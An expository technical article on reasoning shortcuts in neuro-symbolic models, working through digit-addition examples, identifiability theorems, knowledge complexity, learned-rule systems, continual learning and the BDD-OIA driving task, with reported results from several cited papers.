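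Joint networks do learn shortcuts in practice. Marconato, Teso and Passerini tested exclusive-or on three bits, where each answer has four explanations and the formula gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 perfect readings. They fed the network the three bits themselves instead of images. It could have succeeded by copying its input, but it learned a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues also cite nine papers in which standard training led neuro-symbolic models to learn shortcuts.

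### When no wrong reading is left

The counting formula leaves out mixtures, but a theorem by Marconato and colleagues covers them. It uses the formula's three assumptions and adds one condition on the symbolic layer. Under these conditions, if the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero, the symbols are identifiable, meaning that every model that perfectly fits the training distribution reads them correctly.

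The further condition, extremality, prevents a model from assigning probability 1 to an answer when it divides its probability between symbols that imply different answers. If a model puts all its probability on the digit pair (0, 1), the sum is 1 with certainty, and if it puts it all on (0, 2), the sum is 2 with certainty. If it splits its probability 60 to 40 between the two pairs, the more likely sum has a probability of only 0.6. Models such as DeepProbLog satisfy extremality, as does the semantic loss. Logic Tensor Networks satisfy it with suitable definitions of "and" and "or".

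The proof is short for a probabilistic model with a joint network. A perfect fit means that the correct answer has probability 1 on every training input, so every combination of symbols to which the model gives nonzero probability must produce that answer. If the model gives nonzero probability to a wrong combination c on an input whose true symbols are g, then c must produce the same answer as g. The map that sends g to c and leaves every other combination unchanged therefore preserves every answer. Since this map differs from the correct reading, it is a deterministic shortcut. If the task has no deterministic shortcuts, no such c exists, and the model must give the true symbols a probability of 1.

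A shared classifier cannot change how it reads a digit in one pair alone, so we have to consider each digit across all its pairs. For each digit, we can choose any reading to which the classifier gives some probability. Because the classifier reads the two images independently, every pair of chosen readings also has some probability, so its sum must be right. The chosen readings therefore form a map that preserves all the training sums. If the correct map is the only map that does this, the classifier gives no probability to any wrong digit.

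The theorem covers complete digit addition with a shared classifier, where pairs of equal digits rule out every wrong map. It gives no guarantee for a joint network on the same data, because many wrong maps remain possible there. It also applies only to models that fit the whole training distribution perfectly, and does not establish whether training will produce one.

### Knowledge complexity and unbounded symbol risk

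Another way to measure a task's ambiguity is to count the combinations of symbols that an answer rules out. In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) define knowledge complexity as the average of this count over the answers in the data. If there are C possible combinations, its maximum is C − 1, reached when every answer leaves exactly one combination.

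Digit addition has 100 combinations. A sum of 8 leaves nine of them and rules out 91. If all digits are equally common, a sum with n possible pairs occurs with probability n/100 and leaves n pairs, so the average number left is

Different pairs of digits can have the same sum, so a system can misread the digits and still output the correct sum. If two digits are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 9, the average number of ordered pairs that share their sum, including the true pair, is (1² + 2² + … + 9² + 10² + 9² + … + 2² + 1²) / 100 = 670 / 100 = 6.7.

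The knowledge complexity is therefore 100 − 6.7 = 93.3, which is less than the 99 needed to leave no ambiguity.

Knowledge complexity depends on the training data as well as the rule. A training set containing only 0 + 0 = 0 would have a knowledge complexity of 99, because no other pair of digits adds up to 0. If the only example were 0 + 1 = 1, the value would be 98, because 1 + 0 also equals 1.

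Yang and colleagues then compare two risks. The output risk is the average of −log P(s), the loss that training reduces. The symbol risk is the average of −log of the probability that the network gives to the true symbols, the loss one would use if the digit labels were available. They prove that if the knowledge complexity is below C − 1 and the network can represent every possible map from inputs to symbols, some network has an output risk of zero and an infinite symbol risk.

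A single misread pair can make the symbol risk infinite. Take a joint network that reads every pair correctly and with certainty, except that it reads (3, 5) as (4, 4). It gives every correct sum a probability of 1, so the output risk is zero. But it gives the true symbols for (3, 5) a probability of 0, and −log 0 is infinite, so the average symbol loss is infinite too, even though the network reads 99 of the 100 pairs correctly. An infinite symbol risk means that a low output loss puts no limit on the symbol loss, but it doesn't mean that most of the digits are wrong.

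In the worst case, a joint network misreads every pair except (0, 0) and (9, 9), which are the only pairs that give their sums, and still adds perfectly. If all pairs were equally common, its output accuracy would be 100 percent and its symbol accuracy 2 percent. The proof by Yang and colleagues describes a network that misreads all inputs. Those two pairs rule that out for addition, but a single misread pair is enough for the theorem.

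Knowledge complexity is of limited use for comparing rules because it does not take the network into account. When all four combinations of bits are equally common, it is 1.5 for "or", which returns 1 if at least one bit is 1, and 2 for exclusive-or, with a maximum of 3 for both. By this measure "or" is the more ambiguous rule. This is true for joint networks, where "or" has 26 shortcuts and exclusive-or has 15, but the order is reversed for a shared classifier. Under "or", two 0s give 0 and two 1s give 1, so pairs of equal bits determine how each bit must be read and no shortcut remains. Exclusive-or still allows the shortcut that swaps 0 and 1.

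Yang and colleagues also tested the measure on digit addition. They built six training sets of 30,000 pairs each and measured how accurately the models read individual digits. The average number of digit pairs consistent with a sum ranged from 7.40 in the least ambiguous set to 8.80 in the most ambiguous. A version of abductive learning guided by the network's own confidence read 89.61 percent of digits correctly on the least ambiguous set and 4.04 percent on the most ambiguous. With the sets ordered from least to most ambiguous, DeepProbLog's digit accuracy was 22.85 percent on the first, 53.22 percent on the third and 2.75 percent on the last. Yang and colleagues attribute its poor results on the easier sets to unstable training.

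These results show that ambiguous labels make the digits harder to learn, but they are weak evidence about shortcuts. On the most ambiguous set, the abductive method got only 33.20 percent of test sums right and DeepProbLog 25.36 percent. A model that had learned a shortcut would get all its training sums right, but the paper does not report training accuracy. Some of the models may instead have failed to learn addition.

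### Why the equal-digits proof still holds

For complete digit addition, the equal-digits proof shows that there are no wrong readings, while the formula for joint networks gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸. Both results are correct because they apply to different networks. The proof relies on a shared classifier, which reads both images of a digit the same way.

For a joint network, the readings of the two images are separate unknowns, even when both show a 3. If the network reads those two 3s correctly, it may still read a 3 differently next to a 5. Each of the 100 digit pairs is a separate problem, and solving one does not help solve the others.

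The 60-readings example uses a shared classifier, but its data lack the pairs that the proof needs. No digit appears next to itself, and none appears in both sums. A joint network would also have exactly 60 perfect readings of these two pairs, so sharing the classifier makes no difference to the count.

| Rule and training data | Shortcuts, joint network | Shortcuts, shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
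| Exclusive-or, all 4 combinations | 15 | 1 |
| Addition, only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 | 59 | 59 |
| Addition, all 100 pairs | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 0 |

Marconato and colleagues agree that complete digit addition has no shortcuts for a classifier that reads each image separately, citing the k-unambiguity condition. Bembenek and Murray claim only that some rules make symbol correctness impossible to guarantee. Exclusive-or is such a rule whichever network reads the bits, but addition with a shared classifier is not. The disagreement is therefore about how much high output accuracy proves when nobody has checked the network and the data. Someone can rely on the equal-digits proof if they know that the model uses a shared classifier and that the training data contain all pairs, but not if they know only that 99 percent of the sums are right.

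### What sets the number of shortcuts

According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the coverage of the training data, the training objective and the network. Each corresponds to a part of the counting formula, and changing any one alone can change the count.

A small change to the rule can create a shortcut. Suppose the model has to return only the last digit of the sum, so that 7 + 6 gives 3 instead of 13. Pairs of equal digits now allow each digit to be read either correctly or shifted by 5, wrapping around from 9 to 0, because shifting both digits by 5 leaves the last digit of their sum unchanged. The other pairs require the network to shift either all the digits or none. A shared classifier trained on all 100 pairs therefore has exactly one shortcut, which reads 3 as 8, 5 as 0 and so on. Exclusive-or works the same way, since it returns the remainder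 when the sum of two bits is divided by 2.

Rules can also remove ambiguity. Marconato and colleagues give the example of two bits combined as twice the first plus the second. Each of the four combinations gives a different answer, so even a joint network has no shortcuts. The same would hold for digits combined as ten times the first plus the second, because each of the 100 pairs gives a different answer.

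Coverage determines how many equations a reading must satisfy. In the example with 60 readings, adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set removes all 59 shortcuts. The first new sum forces the network to read the 5 correctly. It must then read the 4 correctly to satisfy 4 + 5 = 9, the 3 to satisfy 5 + 3 = 8, and the 2 to satisfy 3 + 2 = 5. Adding more images of the original pairs, however many, could not remove these shortcuts. The two new pairs would not remove any shortcuts for a joint network, which could still read the original two pairs in 60 ways.

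The training objective determines which readings count as a perfect fit. It often includes a reconstruction loss, which trains a second network to redraw the input from the predicted symbols and penalizes the model when the drawing is wrong. A reading that maps both 2 and 5 to 4 then scores badly, because the second network receives a 4 in both cases and cannot redraw both correctly. Of the 60 readings, 36 map the four digits to four different digits, and all of these still fit perfectly. Only one of them is correct, so 35 shortcuts remain.

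Reconstruction also leaves many shortcuts for joint networks. If n combinations share an answer, the network can no longer merge them but can still rearrange them. Marconato, Teso and Passerini therefore replace n to the power n with n!, the number of ways to order n things. For three-bit exclusive-or, this reduces the number of perfect readings from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576, and the network they trained with reconstruction still learned a wrong one. For complete digit addition, the same formula gives about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ perfect readings.

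The choice of network has the largest effect in digit addition, where replacing a joint network with a shared classifier removes every shortcut if all pairs are present. That replacement is easy because each digit comes as a separate image, but it is harder when one image contains several symbols. In the driving tasks that Marconato and colleagues discuss, a model has to find pedestrians and red lights in the same dashcam image, where they are not already separated.

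## The case that correct answers are enough, and what misread symbols break

On a third view, a model that misreads digits but always gets the sum right does everything an adding machine should, because the symbols are internal workings and only the answers matter. Marconato and colleagues concede much of this, though their overview is mostly a warning about reasoning shortcuts. They write that shortcuts "are not an issue" in applications where answers only need to be accurate and obey the rules.

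A reasoning shortcut does not reduce accuracy on familiar data. Methods such as DeepProbLog compute the answer from the symbols and cannot return one that breaks a rule, even if the symbols are wrong. For example, if the rules forbid a driving model to output "stop" and "move forward" together, it never does so, even if it misidentifies everything on the road. Models trained with the semantic loss lack this guarantee because they do not apply the rules after training.

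A comparison with ordinary networks also favours this view. A model with wrong symbols is no worse as a source of answers than a network that sorts pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. Such a network does not identify digits at all, and its internal features may be just as muddled. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) notes that a single image filter in a purely neural driving model could respond to both red lights and pedestrians.

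However, the guarantee about rules extends to the real road only for rules about outputs alone, such as the ban on stopping and moving forward together. If a rule connects symbols to outputs, it is guaranteed to hold only for the symbols that the network supplies. For example, a model that reads a 3 and a 5 as a 4 and a 5 answers 9, which obeys the rule of addition but is wrong.

### Learning the rule along with the symbols

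Some apparent misreadings may only be differences in labeling. With a fixed addition rule, the symbol 4 means four because the rule adds four whenever it receives that symbol. If the model also has to learn the rule, no symbol has a meaning in advance. The network could output symbol 7 for every handwritten 3, as long as the learned rule treats symbol 7 as a three. A person could match the symbols to the digits after training.

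*Deep Symbolic Learning* (Daniele, Campari and colleagues, 2023) presents a system of this kind. Its perception network gives each image a confidence for each of ten symbols, and the system picks one. Its rule is a ten-by-ten table with one cell for each pair of symbols. Each cell has trainable weights for the 19 possible sums, and the system picks one sum per cell in the same way. During training it usually picks the option with the highest confidence, but it sometimes picks one at random to explore alternatives. In testing it always picks the option with the highest confidence.

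Each answer depends on three choices: the two symbols and the content of one table cell. The system's confidence in the answer is the lowest of its confidences in these choices. Suppose it picks the first symbol with confidence 0.9, the second with 0.6 and the cell's sum with 0.8. Its confidence in the answer is then 0.6. If the answer is right, the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and training raises the 0.6 confidence. If the answer is wrong, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and training lowers that confidence. The loss doesn't include the other two confidences, so each example directly adjusts either one symbol reading or one table cell.

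Over ten runs, Deep Symbolic Learning got an average of 98.8 percent of test sums right. Daniele and colleagues list 97.2 percent for DeepProbLog, 97.3 percent for NeurASP and 97.9 percent for DeepStochLog, a related system. Those three were given the addition rule, while Deep Symbolic Learning had to learn it. A harder version used a separate network for each image, each with 20 available symbols instead of ten. It still got 97.9 percent right and learned to ignore the extra symbols.

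Before any matching, the confusion matrix had only one large count in each row and each column, so the network was telling the digits apart. The large counts were scattered off the diagonal, as they might be for a very poor digit reader, because the network's labels for the digits were arbitrary. Daniele and colleagues reordered the columns to put as many images as possible on the diagonal, then reordered the table of rules to match. Every rule in the table then agreed with ordinary addition.

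### When renaming is enough

Renaming works if every digit has its own symbol. For addition with a shared classifier and all 100 digit pairs, correct sums guarantee this. Write r(d) for the symbol that the network gives to the digit d, and T(a, b) for the table's answer to the symbols a and b. All the sums are right if

T(r(i), r(j)) = i + j for every pair of digits i and j.

Suppose 3 and 4 shared a symbol s. Then T(s, s) would have to be 6 for 3 + 3 and 8 for 4 + 4. A cell can hold only one answer, so 3 and 4 must have different symbols, and the same is true of any other two digits.

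Someone who knows that the model has learned to add can identify all ten symbols from the table's diagonal, without any digit labels. For example, if T(s, s) is 6, the symbol s stands for 3. The result also holds for two separate networks, because if the first network gave 3 and 4 the same symbol, one cell would have to hold both 3 + j and 4 + j.

Renaming can also repair some shortcuts in models with a fixed rule. Of the 59 wrong readings that fit both 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, one turns 4 into 3, 5 into 6, 3 into 1 and 2 into 4. Its four outputs are all different, so a person with a few labelled digits could translate each one back to the correct digit. Another reads 4 and 5 correctly but turns 3 into 1 and 2 into 4. No renaming can repair this one, because the network outputs 4 for both a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 2.

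### When the rule and the symbols are both wrong

A learned rule can make this problem worse, because it can adapt to symbols that merge several digits. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call the result a joint reasoning shortcut. In such a shortcut, the perception network and learned rule together fit the training data perfectly, but the symbols, the rule or both differ from the true ones, even after renaming.

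In their main example, the task is only to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. Suppose the training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtract the second symbol from the first. Two even digits give 0 − 0 = 0, two odd digits give 1 − 1 = 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1 − 0 = 1. If 0 means "even" and 1 means "odd", every training answer is right.

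This model wrongly assigns five digits to each symbol, and its rule subtracts where it should add. An even digit followed by an odd one therefore gives the wrong answer, 0 − 1 = −1. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model with a learned rule on these pairs, and it scored 0.99 on the kinds of pair it had seen in training but 0.01 on even digits followed by odd ones.

If a model is trained only on whether sums are odd or even, the digits remain ambiguous even when the rule is fixed, the classifier is shared and the data contain all pairs of digits. A reading gives the right answers if it keeps every digit's parity (odd or even) or reverses every digit's parity. Each digit then has five possible readings, so 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 readings give the right answers, and only one of them identifies every digit correctly. Learning the rule adds more possibilities. For example, a model that uses only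 the symbols 0 and 1 needs only four cells of a ten-by-ten addition table, and the other 96 can contain anything. In a version of the task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 joint shortcuts with a learned one.

They compared several models on ordinary addition and on odd-or-even sums. Every model processed each image separately. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule, while the others had to learn theirs. The concept-bottleneck model passes its symbols to an ordinary trainable layer, and the self-explaining network also has to redraw the images from its symbols. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's examples that the model identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Collapse is the share of available symbols that the model never uses.

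| Model | Digits, ordinary addition | Answers, odd or even | Digits, odd or even | Collapse, odd or even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilities | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

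The models that learned their rules have low digit scores because they merge several digits into one symbol. Unfamiliar symbol names are not the cause, since Bortolotti and colleagues matched symbols to digits as well as they could before scoring. A collapse of 0.80 means that Deep Symbolic Learning used two of its ten symbols. If one symbol covers the five odd digits and the other the five even ones, the matching can assign each symbol to only one digit. The model finds all images of that digit, but only a fifth of the images with that symbol show it, which gives an F1 score of 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33. The other eight digits score 0, so the average over all ten is 0.07, which matches the measured score.

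The learned rules were no better than the symbols. When Bortolotti and colleagues gave each model's rule the true digits instead of the model's own readings, Deep Symbolic Learning's rule scored 0.52, about the level of guessing. The same system had learned ordinary addition perfectly, so the task made the difference. Odd-or-even labels separate the digits into only two groups, whereas the labels for ordinary addition distinguish all ten.

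### Explanations and corrections

People often choose neuro-symbolic models because they can see how the model reached its answer. If a model reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, its explanation for the answer 8 is "4 + 4 = 8". Bembenek and Murray point out that this explanation fits the output but not the input. To find the error, someone has to compare the digits with the images, because the arithmetic is correct.

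Correcting one symbol can also make such a model's answer wrong. Suppose a person notices that the first digit is really a 3 and changes only that symbol. The model now adds 3 and 4 and answers 7, which is wrong. The earlier answer was right only because the two errors cancelled. Bortolotti and colleagues include this kind of intervention, along with debugging, among the uses that shortcuts undermine.

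A defender of the third view could reply that nothing is lost, since an ordinary network would give no explanation either. But a wrong explanation can mislead people in a way that a missing one can't. The symbols in a neuro-symbolic model have names such as "3" or "red light", and Marconato and colleagues observe that people tend to assume the names match the meanings, as they do in an ordinary logic program.

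### New rules and proofs

A model with correct symbols can take on a new task with a change of rule and no further training. Bembenek and Murray give the example of replacing addition with subtraction. For a 3 and a 5 the answer should be 3 − 5 = −2, but a model that reads two 4s answers 0. In general, if the first reading is too high by e and the second too low by e, the errors cancel in the sum but add up in the difference:

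(a + e) − (b − e) = a − b + 2e.

The model's score on sums gives no hint of this, since both errors were invisible there.

Deep Symbolic Learning can reuse its symbols even though their names are arbitrary. Daniele and colleagues kept the perception network from the addition task, replaced the table with an empty one, and trained on subtraction with one example for each pair of digits. The system got 98.1 percent of the differences right. This is good evidence that the names do not matter as long as each digit has its own symbol. A network that has learned only to tell odd digits from even ones could not do this, because no table can recover ten digits from two symbols.

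Proofs about the model have the same weakness. Bembenek and Murray consider the claim that the sum of two digits is at least as large as either digit. One can prove this from the addition rule alone, because digits are never negative. If the model is symbol correct, the proof also covers the handwritten digits. Otherwise it covers only the digits as the model reads them. A model that reads a 9 and a 2 as a 3 and a 2 answers 5, which is less than the handwritten 9 but does not contradict the proof. If a shortcut model gets every sum right, the claim is also true of the handwritten digits, but the proof does not establish this, because one would have to know separately that the sums are right.

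Engineers can also use symbols to state properties they want to prove about another network. To verify that a car always stops for pedestrians, they need a definition of "pedestrian" that applies to raw images. Marconato and colleagues describe a method that takes this definition from a trained perception network, perhaps one from a third party. If that network's "pedestrian" symbol responds to something other than pedestrians, the proof may be logically sound and still not show that the car stops for people.

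### Errors carried into later tasks

In continual learning, a model learns several tasks in turn without keeping all the earlier data. Experiments in this setting measure how much harm a shortcut does later. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* tests this with two addition tasks in sequence. The first consists of four sums of even digits: 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8. The second contains every sum of two odd digits.

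DeepProbLog often learned a particular shortcut on the first task. A handwritten 4 looks like a 9, so the network read 4 as 9. To keep 4 + 6 = 10, it then had to read 6 as 1. It also had to read 0 as 5 to keep 0 + 6 = 6, 8 as 3 to keep 4 + 8 = 12, and 2 as 7 to keep 2 + 8 = 10. The network got all four sums right but misread every digit.

After the first task, renaming could still have repaired this model, because the five even digits had five different symbols. The second task includes pairs of equal odd digits, so the network has to read the odd digits correctly. The symbol 9 now stands for both 4 and 9, and the other even digits also share symbols with odd ones, so renaming can no longer repair the model.

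The paper compares two methods for remembering the first task. Dark Experience Replay stores some earlier examples with the model's old outputs and trains on them again. The paper's own method, COOL, also stores the old digit readings and penalizes the network for changing them. Both had digit labels for 10 percent of the training examples. Averaged over the two tasks, the results were:

| Method | Sums right | Digits right |
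|---|---|---|
| Dark Experience Replay | 77.5% | 49.5% |
| COOL | 70.7% | 80.2% |

A digit accuracy of 49.5 percent is about what one would expect from a network that reads odd digits correctly and even digits wrongly. Replay read digits less accurately than COOL but got more sums right, as the third view predicts for familiar data. On combinations of digits that appeared in neither task, replay got 6.8 percent of the sums right and COOL got 57.1 percent.

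In a second experiment, the model sees two objects and has to determine whether they have the same colour and the same shape. Each of five tasks introduces two new colours and two new shapes, which never appear in later tasks. The model can therefore reuse the same two colour symbols each time, for example one for both grey and green and another for both red and blue. Its answers can still be correct within each task, but it would judge a grey object and a green one to be the same colour.

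In that experiment, a simpler replay method with no symbol labels got 85.3 percent of the answers right on familiar tasks, and COOL, with 10 percent of the labels, got 85.2 percent. But the replay method identified only 10.2 percent of the colours and shapes correctly, compared with 87.9 percent for COOL. On new combinations of the familiar objects, the replay method got 26.3 percent of the answers right and COOL got 91.9 percent. Someone who checked only the answers on familiar tasks would have had no reason to prefer either model.

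### Pedestrians and red lights

The most discussed case outside arithmetic is a driving task based on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images labeled with the actions a car may take. In a simplified version, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model can report a red light whenever either is present, never report a pedestrian, and still stop whenever it should. More images cannot expose the error, because this model gives the same answer as one that identifies both correctly, for every combination of pedestrians and lights.

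Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested DeepProbLog on a fuller version of the task, with four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 yes-or-no symbols for what is in the scene. They also trained one variant of the model with labels for the symbols, and another that learned the symbols only from those labels and used the rules only to choose the action. They compared these with CBM-AUC, an earlier model that learns from symbol labels and replaces the rules with a trainable layer. The table gives average F1 scores (0 to 100) on test images.

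| Model | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, action and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Perception trained on symbol labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Training on actions alone gave DeepProbLog the best action score in this table and by far the worst symbol score. For some actions, it gave every scene the same symbols. Adding symbol labels raised its symbol score by 21 points but lowered its action score by about three, so someone who cares only about actions has a reason to leave the labels out. But a model can score well on actions without such poor symbols. CBM-AUC came within a point of DeepProbLog's best action score and had a much higher symbol score.

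These scores do not separate shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. The definition of a reasoning shortcut requires a perfect fit, and an action score of 71.4 is far from that. Some errors may reflect how hard it is to recognize objects in traffic. Some labels were also poor. In many images that called for a left turn, the annotators had marked the symbols needed to infer the turn as absent. The experiment shows that a model can predict symbols much worse than its competitors and still choose actions about as well, but it does not measure how often the model confused pedestrians with red lights.

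The same paper uses a thought experiment to show why that confusion matters. Suppose engineers reuse the perception network in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, provided no pedestrian is in the road. A person steps into the road, and the network labels the scene as a red light with no pedestrian. Under the old rule this error was harmless because the vehicle would have stopped anyway, but under the new rule the ambulance drives on.

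Renaming could prevent the accident if the network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, since exchanging the two names makes the new rule work. If the network reports both as red lights, renaming cannot help, because the symbols passed to the ambulance's rule are the same whether a light is red or a person is in the road.

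## Does training find the right digits when the data allow no others?

If a shared classifier trains on all 100 digit pairs, only one reading of the digits gets every sum right, because the pairs of equal digits rule out the others. Training may still fail to find it, because gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, a state that no small step improves although a better one exists. Bembenek and Murray measured how often this happens in 600 training runs, 100 for each of three training methods in each of two experiments.

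Every run used 30,000 training pairs, 5,000 test pairs, and 15 epochs (passes through the training data). Bembenek and Murray kept the model from the epoch with the highest training accuracy. They used one network design and one learning rate throughout, so the results don't show how each method performs at its best settings.

### Three ways to turn a sum into feedback

The three methods differ in how they choose among the digit pairs that add up to a given sum. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, so the label is 8. Partway through training, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.5 of being a 4, 0.4 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 9. It gives the second image 0.5 for 4, 0.4 for 5 and 0.1 for 9. Since 9 cannot be part of a sum of 8, the only pairs left are two 4s, with probability 0.25, and the true pair, with probability 0.16.

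**MULTIPLE** weighs every possible pair by its current probability, as DeepProbLog does. The pair of 4s gets 61 percent of the weight and the true pair gets 39 percent. For the first image, the push on the raw score is therefore +0.11 for 4 and −0.01 for 3.

**CLOSEST**, based on SMTLayer, treats the single pair that best matches the network's current guesses as the true label. Here that pair is two 4s. With the usual loss for labelled digits, the pushes for the first image are +0.5 for 4 and −0.4 for 3, so even a narrow lead for the wrong pair produces a strong push towards it.

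**RANDOM** stores one pair for each training example and repeatedly revises it. It makes a random change that preserves the sum, and adopts the new pair if it is closer to the network's guesses. Otherwise it adopts the new pair with some probability, which is high for the first ten epochs and then falls. Early in training, any of the nine pairs that add up to 8 may serve as the label. Later, the label depends largely on the network's own guesses.

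### Random starting networks

In the first experiment, the 100 runs of each method used the same data but started from different random networks. RANDOM reached about 0.98 output and symbol accuracy in every run. It took longer than the other methods to reach this accuracy, and its scores were still rising when training ended. MULTIPLE reached 0.98 on both measures in 94 runs. In the other six, its mean output accuracy was 0.48 and its symbol accuracy was 0.00.

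CLOSEST depended heavily on the starting network. Its runs fell into five classes:

| Class | Digits read correctly | Output accuracy | Symbol accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 43 |
| D | 9 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 22 |
| E | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 25 |

Only a quarter of the runs learned all ten digits. The most common result was a model that misread two of them. Such a model can read both digits correctly in at most about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of pairs, which is close to the measured 61 percent. In classes B to D the errors seldom cancelled in the sum, so symbol accuracy and output accuracy are almost the same. Only class A has a large gap between them.

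CLOSEST gets stuck because it settles on pairs too early. On average, 81 percent of the training examples kept the pair that CLOSEST had assigned in the first epoch, when the network had barely begun to learn. The network then learned to reproduce those guesses, so CLOSEST kept assigning them.

### Why half the sums come out right

MULTIPLE's six failures and class A of CLOSEST share a pattern. The network reads each digit d sometimes as d + k and sometimes as d − k, usually with k = 1. For images of a 3 and a 5, this gives four combinations:

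| 3 read as | 5 read as | Predicted sum | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | no |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | no |

If the network reads half of the images too high and half too low, independently of each other, the two errors cancel in half of the sums. If it reads a share h of the images too high, the share of correct sums is 2h(1 − h). With 40 percent too high and 60 percent too low, 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the sums are correct, the same as MULTIPLE's mean score in its failed runs. The digits at the ends of the range don't favor either direction. When k = 1, the network can only read a 0 too high, as 1, and a 9 too low, as 8, and these two digits are equally common.

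A small calculation shows why training doesn't escape from this state. Suppose the network gives every image a probability of 0.49 of being one too high, 0.49 of being one too low, and 0.02 of being the true digit. Reading the 3 and the 5 as two 4s then has probability 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.2401, and so does reading them as a 2 and a 6. The true pair has probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. MULTIPLE therefore gives the true pair a weight of only about 0.0008. The push on the score for reading the 3 as a 3 is 0.0008 − 0.02, or about −0.019, so training makes the correct reading even less likely.

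More generally, let p be the probability of the true digit for both images, with the rest split evenly between its two neighbours. The true pair's share of the weight is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/2),

which is greater than p only if p is greater than one third. Above that point training strengthens the correct reading, and below it training weakens it. CLOSEST behaves similarly but more abruptly: when the true digit is less likely than its neighbours, it picks two 4s or a 2 and a 6, never a 3 and a 5. Both errors would have to be corrected at once to keep the sum right, and neither method makes that jump.

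The sums 0 and 18 should help, because only one pair of digits gives each. But the stuck models from MULTIPLE and CLOSEST misread 0s and 9s too, which Bembenek and Murray call a missed opportunity. One likely reason is that a 0 is paired with another 0 only one time in ten, which is too rare to outweigh the other pairs. In those, reading the 0 as a 1 still gives the right sum whenever the network reads the partner one too low.

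RANDOM escapes because, on data with all pairs of digits, even blind guesses pick the correct digit more often than any other. Suppose it picked evenly among the pairs that fit each sum. An image of a 3 appears with every possible partner, so its sums range from 3 to 12. Only the digit 3 is possible for all of them, since a 2 cannot be part of a sum of 12 and a 4 cannot be part of a sum of 3. Averaged over all partners, the guess for this image would be 3 about 14.7 percent of the time and 2, the next most common guess, 13.3 percent of the time. The lead is small, but it exists for every digit, and thousands of images contribute to it. By the time RANDOM starts to rely on the network, the network already leans towards the correct digits.

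### Equal digits and a good start

The second experiment reversed the ranking. Every training and test pair now showed two images of the same digit, and every run started from the same network, which had already reached high output and symbol accuracy in the first experiment. CLOSEST and MULTIPLE stayed at 0.98 on both measures. RANDOM's output accuracy fell to an average of 0.70 and its symbol accuracy to 0.47.

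In principle, these pairs determine every digit. But RANDOM chooses digits for each training example separately, and for a pair of 3s, 2 and 4 give the same sum as 3 and 3. It also allows any two digits to occur together. If it were limited to equal digits, only one pair would fit each sum.

The correct digit no longer has the small lead that let RANDOM succeed in the first experiment. An image of a 3 always comes with the sum 6, and seven pairs of digits add up to 6. Choosing evenly among those pairs would label the image 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 equally often. Ten epochs of such labels can erase what the starting network knew. When RANDOM then begins to follow the network's guesses, there is no longer any reason to expect them to be right. The exceptions are 0 and 9, whose sums can each come from only one pair, and RANDOM's models always read these two digits correctly.

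CLOSEST and MULTIPLE rely on the same false assumption about the pairs, but it does no harm here because the starting network already favours the true digits. Their success therefore does not show that they would learn the digits from equal pairs if the network started out random.

RANDOM's runs fell into seven classes. The last column below gives the expected output accuracy if the network read the listed number of digits perfectly and its errors on the others cancelled half the time.

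| Digits read correctly | Runs | Symbol accuracy | Output accuracy | Expected output accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 13 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 2 | at most 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The measured scores are two to six points below the expected ones, which ordinary mistakes and uneven splits between high and low readings could explain. The half-right pattern therefore seems to apply to each digit here too. In the model with the largest gap, the network confused 5, 6 and 8 with 9. The sum is still right if it reads 5 + 5 as 9 + 1, 6 + 6 as 9 + 3, or 8 + 8 as 9 + 7.

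### Telling a stuck model from a shortcut

None of these failures is a reasoning shortcut, since a shortcut gets every training sum right. The stuck models got between 45 and 86 percent of the test sums right, while successful ones got about 98 percent. A developer could see from the sums alone that something had gone wrong.

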